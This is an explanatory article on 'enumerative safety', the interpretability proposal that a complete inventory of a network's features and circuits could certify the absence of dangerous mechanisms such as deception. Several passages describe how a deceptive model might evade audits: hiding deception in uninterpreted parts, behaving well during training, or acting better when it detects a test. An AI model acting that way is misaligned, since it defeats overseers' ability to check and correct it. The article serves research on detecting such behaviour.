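# Enumerative safety: the argument that a complete inventory of a model's features could rule out dangerous behaviour

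## Features, circuits and superposition

Enumerative safety is the proposal that researchers could show an AI system to be free of certain dangerous mechanisms by listing everything its neural network represents. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic put it forward in 2022 and 2023. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. The words "feature" and "circuit" took on their present meaning in that field with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of a network that classifies images. Two Anthropic papers then developed these ideas into the form the proposal uses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained how a network can hold more features than it has neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted thousands of features from a small language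 model.

### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes on the total. Many networks replace a negative total with zero, a rule called ReLU. A neuron's output for a particular input is its activation. Activity in one neuron excites a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

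A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good enough. The weights then stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every weight and activation, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they represent.

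### Features as directions

The activations of three neurons are three numbers, which can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In the same way, the activations of a layer with thousands of neurons are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, which researchers call activation space.

A feature is a property or concept that the network represents internally, and researchers usually assume it corresponds to a direction in activation space. This is a working definition, because they still disagree about what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without firmly committing to any.

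Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the field, gives the example of a network with three neurons. A researcher feeds it many texts about cats and averages the activations, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow to that point is a candidate for the network's "cat" direction, a pattern across all three neurons rather than the activity of any one. To measure how strongly a new input expresses it, the researcher multiplies the new activations by the matching entries of the arrow and adds up the products. Activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.86, and activations of (0, 0.9, 0.1) score about 0.04, so the first text is probably about cats and the second probably is not.

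The best-known evidence that networks work like this is older than the field. Elhage and colleagues cite the finding that, in a language program that represents each word as a list of numbers, the numbers for "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", are close to the numbers for "queen". Royalty and gender behave like separate arrows that one can add and subtract. More generally, if a network represents features linearly, its activations on any input are a sum of arrows, one for each feature present, scaled by how strongly that feature is present.

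### Why single neurons are poor units

Some neurons stand for one thing, but others do not, which makes a network much harder to understand. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at one particular angle. They supported that reading with seven lines of evidence, including a hand-built replica of the mechanism. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they checked that it was not picking up some visual quality that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

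Such neurons seem to be the norm in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a very small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that attention heads, larger components that move information from one word to another, are also polysemantic.

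Neurons with several meanings make the connections between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why training produces such neurons in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

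Elhage and colleagues then built a network small enough to show the effect completely. Its input is five numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero when its feature is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 when it is present. The network compresses the five numbers into two, then has to rebuild the original five using the same weights in reverse, a bias and the ReLU function. Because only two numbers pass through the middle, the network represents each feature as an arrow on a flat plane or leaves it out.

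The learned arrangement depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were present on every input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, four features had arrows, in two pairs, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five had arrows, arranged as a pentagon.

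The price is interference. No two arrows in a pentagon are perpendicular, so every feature leaks into the readings of the others. In a perfectly regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, a feature that is fully present adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and −0.81 to the readings of the two arrows further round. The ReLU rule wipes out the negative leaks. A negative bias wipes out the positive ones, and slightly longer arrows make up for what the bias takes away from the true reading. With arrows of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a feature that occurs alone comes back perfectly. Two features together do not, as this calculation for the five features (numbered in order around the pentagon) shows:

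| Features fully present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the network has lost both of the features that were there and registers one that was not.

Superposition is still worthwhile when features are "sparse", meaning usually absent, because they seldom occur together. If five independent features are each present on 20% of inputs, two or more of them coincide about 26% of the time. At 10% that falls to 8%, and at 5% to about 2%. The ReLU matters too, as Elhage and colleagues found that without it the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

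A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore, in principle, hold an enormous number of features with little leakage between any two. It is a hypothesis that large models do this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as unproven.

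Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in that case and guesses among three words in the others, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers had tried to train models whose neurons would each mean one thing, and results of this kind persuaded them to give up and take ordinary models apart after training instead.

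### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

The method they turned to is dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal engineers had used long before. Given a large collection of activations, it looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, such that each activation is roughly the sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + …

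The dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, so dictionary learning assumes that features are sparse, meaning only a few are present at a time. Two numbers cannot in general determine five unknowns, but they can if only one of the five is ever present at a time, as in the first row of the table above.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this job quickly enough for billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues applied one to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. It works in four steps:

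1. Encode. The autoencoder takes the 512 activations, multiplies them by its own weights, adds biases and sets negative results to zero. Out comes a longer list, of 4,096 numbers in the version that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with one number for each dictionary entry.
2. Keep few entries active. Bricken and colleagues added a penalty during training that grows with the sum of the 4,096 numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. A later variant, Top-k, simply keeps the *k* largest and discards the rest; Barez and colleagues report typical values of *k* between 32 and 150.
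3. Reconstruct. Each surviving number multiplies its entry's direction, and the sum of the results, plus a constant, is the autoencoder's version of the original 512 activations.
4. Measure the error. The difference between the original and the reconstruction is the reconstruction error, and training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make it small while keeping the list sparse.

A longer list of active entries gives a better reconstruction, but a shorter one is easier to read. The penalty in step 2 also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present, even when the feature is clearly there, a problem that top-k avoids. Training can also lower the penalty without shortening the list, by making every number tiny and every direction very long. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

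To compare results, researchers often divide the length of the error by the length of the original activation, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. For example, if the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the autoencoder returns (3, 3), the error has length 1 and the relative error is 20%. Any features in the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct will be missing from the inventory, and researchers now study the size of that part in large models as a separate topic.

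Training doesn't label the entries, so researchers look at the texts on which an entry is most active and guess what those texts have in common, or have another AI model guess. Then they change the entry's value and check whether the model's output shifts as the guess predicts. Astral Codex Ten mentions an entry from a 512-neuron model that seemed to stand for God. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on the same layer, from 512 to 131,072 entries.

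By 2026 the sparse autoencoder was one tool among several, and Barez and colleagues survey it alongside five others. Transcoders imitate what a layer does to its input, while crosscoders build one dictionary for several layers. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept. The Jacobian lens finds the words that an activation pushes the model towards, and activation verbalisers are models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language.

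### Circuits

Features are what a network represents. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which some of them produce others.

An image classifier might have features for whiskers, pointed ears, tails and wheels, all connected to a later neuron. The weights from whiskers, ears and tail are each 1, the weight from wheels is −2, and the bias is −1.5. If whiskers and ears are fully present, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the neuron fires. A tail alone gives −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. Whiskers, ears and tail together give 1.5, but adding a wheel brings the total down to −0.5. Anyone who knows what the four inputs mean can tell from the weights that the neuron fires when at least two parts of a cat are visible and no wheel is. The later neuron is a crude cat detector, which would miss a cat sitting in a car, and the five features with their four connections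 are a circuit.

Olah and colleagues found circuits of this sort in InceptionV1. One builds a car detector from window and wheel detectors. Another, spanning four layers, processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways and then merges them.

When features are directions spread over many neurons, researchers can calculate the connection between two of them by combining all the weights between the neurons involved. In language models, the nodes of a circuit are often dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders or transcoders. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods trace the circuit behind one output word at a time.

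## How the argument was first stated

The idea of making an AI system safer by examining all of its parts is older than both sparse autoencoders and the theory of superposition. Its early development came mostly from Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who wrote up Olah's views and then developed his own.

### Auditing a model before release

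Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in 2019, when Olah led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of their conversations, but Olah commented that it was a pretty accurate description.

Olah saw the main benefit of interpretability as a "mulligan", a golfer's word for a free second shot. Before releasing a model, developers would apply every interpretability tool they had. If they found that the model had learned something dangerous, they would throw it away and try again. Olah wanted the tools to catch such problems reliably, so that developers would not have to "get lucky". His team measured its progress with an auditing game, in which one researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out the change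 using only interpretability tools, without looking at any misclassified pictures. Ordinary testing could easily miss a change like this, because the network would still classify pictures of only dogs or only cats correctly.

Olah was confident because he believed people can understand a network completely. He compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The result might be as long as the code of the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), but people could read it and it would be faithful to the network. If necessary, researchers could produce it by inspecting every neuron.

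In the comments, Gabriel Goh, another member of the Clarity team, suggested that a readable version could count as "faithful" if it could replace the original network with no effect on final accuracy. That is a demanding standard for most purposes, but accuracy is an average over test pictures, so a readable version could meet it and still lack a mechanism that matters for one picture in a million.

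Olah thought interpretability tools would offer the second chance only if the model wasn't actively trying to deceive them. He also expected networks to become easier to interpret only until they reached roughly human ability, because stronger models seem to form clearer concepts up to that point. Beyond it, he thought their concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien.

### Best-case and worst-case transparency

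*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) stated more precisely what a reliable audit would require. It distinguished best-case transparency, which is understanding some chosen piece of a model, from worst-case transparency, which is the ability to answer questions about the whole model. For example, asking whether a particular neuron is a cat detector is a best-case question, while asking whether there is a cat detector anywhere in the model is a worst-case question.

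It is much easier to show that a model contains a cat detector than to show that it contains none, because finding one settles the first claim but the second requires checking the whole model. Most safety claims are also claims that something is absent. Hubinger wrote that developers need to know that "no part of the model is dangerous", not just that one part is safe.

He arranged the abilities that researchers would need into eight levels. He defined a deceptive model as one that understands its training and behaves well to get through it, a stricter condition than being able to lie.

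| Level | What researchers can do | On deceptive models too? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important pieces of a trained model | No |
| 2 | Understand how training produced those pieces | No |
| 3 | Use their readings of single pieces as a training target, and still get correct readings | No |
| 4 | Establish whether some structure exists anywhere in the model | No |
| 5 | Understand how training produced or prevented that structure | No |
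| 6 | Use their readings of the whole model as a training target, and still get correct readings | No |
| 7 | Establish facts about the whole model and how it developed in training | Yes |
| 8 | Train deception out of a model that is already deceptive | Yes |

Hubinger described a direct way from level 1 to level 4. Researchers would learn to understand more and more individual pieces until they understood the entire model, and "then just check the worst-case property directly". This is enumerative safety, although he didn't use that name. He didn't expect it to be the easiest way. He thought it was more promising to develop tools that stay accurate when developers train against them, and then use those tools to train models that are transparent everywhere.

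He also doubted that understanding the pieces would reveal deception, which he considered the biggest problem. Deception could hide in the parts nobody had understood, or in high-level interactions between understood parts. A deceptive model could also decide not to think about deception very often, or to act as its developers want until something very strange happens. If developers can't tell whether a model is deceptive, they can't tell whether tools that work only on non-deceptive models will work on it.

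Hubinger proposed getting around this by looking for a precursor, something a model must have before it can be deceptive. If deception requires planning far ahead, for example, developers could ensure that the model plans only a short way ahead. The method fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor.

### The "Strategic Picture" of 2022

The argument took its standard form in September 2022, in the section of *Toy Models of Superposition* titled "The Strategic Picture of Superposition". Elhage and colleagues wrote that they would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but that it was unclear how anyone could show this. They thought a promising tool would be the ability to identify all of a model's features and go through them one by one. They described this as having a "universal quantifier" (the logician's term for "for all")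 over the basic units of the network's computation, and wrote that it would be a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits don't exist. Hubinger considered this the same idea as his worst-case transparency.

They also argued that the list could help with "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody has thought of. A complete list of a model's features could reveal something that no one was looking for, whereas a test for deception provides little information about anything else.

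The simplest claim a complete list could support is that the model has no "deceptive behavior" feature. In a footnote to this passage, Elhage and colleagues wrote that this "isn't quite what we want", because a model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts too. A model can hardly summarise a detective novel or warn someone about a fraudulent email without some representation of deceit, so an auditor should expect to find one even in a harmless model. Elhage and colleagues suggested that it may be possible to make a subtler claim, of the form "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z".

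The inventory has to include circuits as well as features, because two models could have exactly the same features, including one for deception, but connect them differently. In the first model, the deception feature might be connected only to a circuit that flags suspicious emails. In the second, it might also be connected to a circuit that determines what the model tells its developers about its own work. A list of features would be the same for both, so only the connections would show which model to worry about.

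The subtler claim is also harder to establish. It covers all deception features, so a single overlooked one could make it false. Somebody also has to identify circuits X, Y and Z, which are not specified in the footnote. For deception it may be possible to guess, since the worrying circuits are presumably those that control what the model tells people. For a problem nobody has thought of, nobody can name the circuits in advance, so the auditor has to read the circuits and notice that something is wrong.

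Anthropic researchers made the same point later, after finding real features. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, reported features for deception, power seeking and dangerous information, among others. The researchers wrote that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought a truly satisfactory analysis would probably involve understanding the circuits in which the features take part.

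### Listing features and "solving superposition"

Elhage and colleagues used the phrase "solution to superposition" for any method that lets researchers list all of a model's features.

Without superposition, listing a model's features would be fairly easy. If every neuron represented one feature, the list of neurons would be the list of features. In parts of the network where single neurons have no special role, researchers could find one interpretable direction, remove it from all the activations and search for the next one in what remains, as in the Gram–Schmidt process.

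It breaks down when directions overlap. In the toy network's pentagon, arrow 1 points right and the others are numbered anticlockwise. Removing arrow 1's direction from an activation deletes the horizontal part and keeps the vertical part. Arrows 2 and 3 then both point straight up, and arrows 4 and 5 both point straight down. After removing the feature they had found, the researchers can no longer tell undiscovered feature 2 from 3, or 4 from 5.

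The equivalence also holds in the other direction, so anyone who has the list can undo the superposition. They can do this with compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics for recovering many numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Suppose the researchers know all five arrows and observe an activation of two numbers. Many combinations of the arrows add up to it, and compressed sensing picks one that uses as few arrows as possible. If the activation is exactly half of arrow 2, the result is (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which means that feature 2 is present at strength 0.5 and the others are absent. The two numbers have become five, as if they came from a larger network with a separate neuron for each feature. Elhage and colleagues call this "unfolding" the activations.

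They added that unfolding works "with high probability", and the pentagon shows why it can fail. If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, their arrows add up to exactly 0.62 times arrow 2. The explanation that uses the fewest features is then that feature 2 is present at strength 0.62, which is wrong even though the list of features is complete. If features are rare enough, this seldom happens, and that is good enough for most scientific purposes. But a claim about every possible input must also hold in the rare cases, and a user who wanted to confuse the auditors could look for them deliberately.

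Compressed sensing also gives an idea of how long the list might be. If each of *n* features is present on a fraction *p* of inputs, a toy network needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to −*n* × *p* × ln *p*. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, this allows about 22 features per dimension when each is present on 1% of inputs, 145 at 0.1%, and 72,000 at one in a million. Because many features can be present at once, the number of features of a given rarity grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

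Elhage and colleagues argued that several other kinds of interpretability also depend on solving superposition. One is the study of circuits, because the weights between polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret. Superposition makes even crude methods unreliable. For instance, one might try to detect manipulation by checking whether a new activation points in roughly the same direction as activations recorded during known cases of deception. But unrelated features in superposition can have overlapping directions, so the similarity may not indicate deception.

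### Three routes to a solution

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways of solving superposition and discussed the difficulties of each.

The first approach was to build models without superposition. This was easy in the toy networks, where a penalty on the size of the activations removed superposition but led to more errors. The researchers expected a large loss of performance in a large language model, because rare features gain most from superposition and language is full of them. For example, language models know about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in well under one in a million tokens (the words or word fragments that such models read). A model without superposition might need many times as many neurons to know as much.

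"Toy Models of Superposition" suggested that a competitive model could be built without superposition, the sharing of neurons between features, because models are limited by computation and not by their number of neurons. Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input, so a neuron used only for German text needs no computation when the text is French. If this were true of all idle neurons, giving each feature its own neuron would take no more computation than superposition. The toy experiments offered some further hope, since superposition disappeared abruptly at certain settings instead of gradually. Even a poor model without superposition would be useful for research, since its true features would be known and could be used to test other methods.

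The second way was to leave the model as it is and find the feature directions after training, which is a dictionary learning problem. This would not harm the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues expected it to be harder in other respects. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The features found are spread over neurons and are not parts of the network's structure. Training no longer helps, because the amount of superposition is already fixed. They also expected engineering on a different scale, and imagined a table with millions of columns for neurons and billions of rows for tokens, and a dictionary with perhaps a thousand or more times as many entries as there are neurons.

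The third way combined the first two. Developers could train models to have less superposition, which would make it easier for researchers to extract the features. Elhage and colleagues thought a small reduction would do little harm, because training settles near the amount of superposition that gives the best performance, and small changes near an optimum have little effect.

They believed that all three approaches would work if the model did not have to perform well, but that all three looked very difficult for modern language models. Researchers later put most of their effort into the second, which led to the sparse autoencoder. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites the sparse autoencoder as an example of theory leading to a practical tool.

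### Why local bases are not enough

In the toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and only features that rarely did so overlapped. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of perpendicular directions a local basis. Within a narrow range of inputs, then, there may be no superposition. Someone who studied a language model only on Python code, for example, might be able to find the relevant features one by one and understand the model's behaviour on code quite well.

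They warned that this was unlikely to be enough for safety. A useful statement about a model's safety has to hold for everything the model might encounter, including inputs unlike any in its training data. The account of the model's behaviour on Python code may be correct and still give no information about its behaviour on a business negotiation, or on a mixture of the two. Features that are never active together within either range may interfere when the two are combined.

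### *Interpretability Dreams*

Eight months later, Olah (2023) collected the long-term hopes behind this research in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams*. He wrote that, for safety, people want to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning typically deals in expected values, which are averages over a range of inputs, whereas the worry about AI systems concerns the worst case and inputs outside that range. If a model lies on one prompt in a billion, a test of a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, even though the claim that the model never lies is false.

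Olah thought researchers might be able to evaluate such claims if they could solve both superposition and what he called scalability, the problem of understanding a model with an enormous number of features. A complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over" that would in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour. He took slight comfort that people may only be concerned with deliberate failures, but added that it was very unclear how to define them.

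Olah hoped that features would turn out to be organised, which would let the approach scale. Researchers had already found neurons in language models that seemed to follow a pattern of "token X in language Y". Such a pattern describes a whole family of features at once, much as the structure of a database makes it possible to understand millions of entries. AI systems might also interpret the features, but Olah was wary of relying on this because auditors would have to trust the AI that helps them. Ways around that problem might make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods.

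He also explained why he preferred to work upwards from small parts rather than search directly for something like deception. Researchers can easily find what they are looking for in a network even when it isn't there. In a vision model, a simple classifier can detect dog heads in a layer that has no dog-head feature, because the layer has features for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very well. Claims about small circuits, by contrast, can be checked almost like mathematics. Olah repeated a hope from the 2020 paper *Zoom In* that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about its circuits.

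Olah called the idea of enumerating features "vague" and "highly speculative", and wrote that the research direction had a significant chance of not working. He warned at the start of the note that it was about what the researchers found inspiring, and that it was far from clear that any of it would be possible.

### The name

Neither the "Strategic Picture" nor *Interpretability Dreams* uses the expression "enumerative safety". One of its earliest written uses is in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023), a critical essay posted in August 2023. Segerie credits the name to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, so it was presumably in circulation before then. Nanda had already written about the idea in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems that he drew up after the 2022 paper.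 He remarked there that if features corresponded to neurons, one could in theory show that a feature is absent by checking that no neuron represents it, but that superposition makes this less simple in reality. By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had turned from complete understanding to more modest goals, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

As Segerie describes it, auditors would inspect the list of features for any related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. This is simpler than the proposal in the 2022 footnote, which is to look for dangerous connections and to expect features like deception to be present anyway. An objection to searching for dangerous features may therefore not apply to searching for dangerous circuits. Segerie, who thinks the strategy is doomed, also addresses the circuit version, and he considers Olah's plan in *Interpretability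 Dreams* to be the same idea stated for circuits.

### The argument in four premises

None of these authors set the argument out step by step. Their reasoning can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's computation consists of features and the connections between them, and researchers could list these. This extends the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions to everything the network does.
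2. Researchers can know that the list is complete. Otherwise the one feature they missed could be the one that drives a harmful circuit.
3. An auditor, who may have help from other AI systems, can read each entry and judge it. For a feature this means knowing what it represents, and for a circuit it means knowing whether what it does is harmful.
4. Facts about the parts settle what the whole model does. If deception could arise from the interaction of harmless-looking parts, as Hubinger feared, an auditor could approve every entry and still be wrong about the model.

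The conclusion is that if an auditor checks the complete inventory and finds no mechanism for a certain kind of harmful behaviour, the model will not behave that way on any input, including inputs nobody has thought to test.

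## What a complete inventory would certify

If all four premises hold, the conclusion covers every possible input. No amount of testing can support a conclusion of that kind.

### Average claims and universal claims

To test a model, developers take inputs from some source, such as a benchmark or a trial with a few thousand users, and count how often a harmful behaviour occurs. Let T stand for the source, and let h(x) be 1 if the behaviour occurs on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Good test results support a claim about an average:

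E[h(x) | x ∼ T] ≤ ε

In words, the expected harm on an input drawn at random from T is at most ε. The certificate that enumerative safety aims at is a universal claim:

∀x: h(x) = 0

A complete inventory would certify that the behaviour does not occur on any input x. This claim does not depend on T, the source of the inputs, so differences between what users and testers write can't make it false.

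Testing never brings ε down to zero. If a million random inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three in a million, and in general the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million rate and a million queries a day will produce one harmful output a day on average. Training doesn't reliably remove such failures because it also minimises an average, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains.

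*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a clean test can mislead. Users may send different kinds of input from those in the test, or they may send far more inputs than the test did. The paper addresses the second problem by measuring how likely each test query was to produce the behaviour, even if it hadn't yet done so, and extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries. In its misuse experiments, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on only 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it improves claims about average behaviour without supporting claims about every possible input.

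Language models can answer the same input differently each time, because they choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

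The last step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, any text has some minute chance of following any input. Strictly speaking, then, it is false to claim that such a model will never print a lie. A weaker claim is that the probability of the behaviour is below some tiny number for every input. Enumerative safety suggests a claim about the mechanism instead, that no input activates a circuit that produces the behaviour.

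Developers still need claims about a model's average behaviour for other purposes. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts a condition from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that people can be happy with a model if it "always behaves acceptably, and achieves a high reward on average". Only the requirement that the model always behave acceptably needs a universal claim.

### How a list of parts can cover every input

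The most direct way to establish a claim about every input is to check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how to do this for aviation networks whose inputs are rounded to fixed steps, which makes the number of possible inputs finite. A computer runs the network on each input, compares the output with a table of correct answers, and stores a correction wherever they differ. The resulting guarantee covers every valid input and doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

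Language models have far too many inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has 4,699 digits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) uses a comparison with computer programs to explain how this could work. Programs can have enormous numbers of possible inputs, yet programmers can often work out what a program will do on all of them, because the code is a much shorter description of its behaviour than a list of inputs and outputs would be. For example, if a cash machine's code refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, a programmer who has read that line knows this holds for every amount without trying any. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour, but understanding a weight requires knowing which features it connects, just as understanding a line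 of code requires knowing what its variables stand for.

If the premises hold, the universal claim follows in four steps:

1. If the model shows the behaviour on some input, it must contain a mechanism that produces it (premise 4).
2. Every mechanism in the model is in the inventory (premises 1 and 2).
3. If such a mechanism is in the inventory, the auditor will recognise it (premise 3).
4. The auditor has gone through the inventory and recognised none, so the model doesn't show the behaviour on any input.

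The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It does not depend on any particular input, so the conclusion extends to inputs that nobody has imagined.

### Three kinds of certificate

An auditor with a complete inventory, I, could sign at least three different statements.

| Certificate | Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The model has no feature of kind K | ∀f ∈ I: f is not of kind K |
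| Disconnection | The model has features of kind K, but none of them feeds a circuit of type Z | ∀f ∈ I: if f is of kind K, then f feeds no circuit of type Z |
| Inspection | An auditor has read every entry and found nothing harmful | ∀e ∈ I: an auditor has read e and judged it harmless |

The absence certificate is the simplest, and it is often what people mean when they summarise enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a report on an AI policy workshop, describes the approach as showing that a model is safe because all its component features are safe, and says a model would count as unsafe if any feature were harmful or had unknown behaviour. Almost every capable model would fail this test, since *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for deception and power seeking in an ordinary commercial model. *Against Almost Every Theory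 of Impact of Interpretability* similarly points out that a feature that seems to represent a gun could belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises guns. An absence certificate is therefore useful only for things that a model can do its job without representing. For example, a model that sorts invoices probably doesn't need a feature for its developers' monitoring software.

Elhage and colleagues suggested the subtler claim, the disconnection certificate. Once somebody has specified K and Z, the question is precise, so a second auditor can repeat the search and should get the same answer.

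Only the inspection certificate could catch unforeseen problems. Suppose an auditor finds a feature in the inventory that is active when a prompt looks like a test and that feeds the circuits that make the model cautious. The auditor could then ask whether the model behaves better when it detects a test, even if they had not thought to ask this before. This certificate is also the hardest to check. It directly establishes only that somebody read every entry, which is evidence about the model only if that reader would have recognised any harmful entry. The auditor's judgement therefore matters much more here than in a search for a specified connection.

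### A worked example

Imagine a model in which one feature, F, makes the model state a falsehood. Two other features feed it. C is the concept of lying and D is "writing fiction", and both lie between 0 and 1. The weights from C and D are both 1 and the bias is −1.5, so:

F = ReLU(C + D − 1.5)

The false-statement feature F is active only if C + D is greater than 1.5, where C is the activation of the lying feature and D is the activation of the feature for writing fiction. Since C is at most 1, D must be greater than 0.5. This gives a disconnection certificate, which shows that the concept of lying can't cause a false statement unless the model represents itself as writing fiction. The certificate holds for every input, even though the auditor hasn't tested any. A million tests that found no false statement would have supported only a claim about average behaviour.

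The proof depends on the upper limit on C as well as the weights, because if C could reach 1.6, F would be active even with no fiction. Real features often have no built-in maximum, so an auditor would have to establish one. The proof also covers only F, and any other feature that could make the model state falsehoods would need its own proof. Studying one circuit in isolation is enough to prove the inequality, but it takes a complete inventory to know that there are no other such features.

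The certificate also concerns what the model represents, which may differ from what is true. D measures whether the model represents its output as fiction. If a user asks for "a scene in which a bank emails its customers" and then sends the email to real people, the request makes D high, so F can become active without violating the certificate.

Now suppose that something the auditor hasn't listed also feeds F. Call its contribution u:

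F = ReLU(C + D + u − 1.5)

| C | D | u | Total before ReLU | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With C at 1 and D at 0, F becomes active when the unexplained input u exceeds 0.5. This input could be a feature missing from the inventory, or the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The dictionaries built so far all leave some of the activations unreconstructed.

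A small u weakens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it. If the auditor can show that u never exceeds 0.2, then F can be active only if D is greater than 0.3. But this limit has to hold on every input. If u is 0.6 on one input in a million and zero on all the others, its average is less than a millionth, but the model can still lie outside fiction on that one input. An auditor who knows only the average size of u can therefore make claims only about the model's average behaviour.

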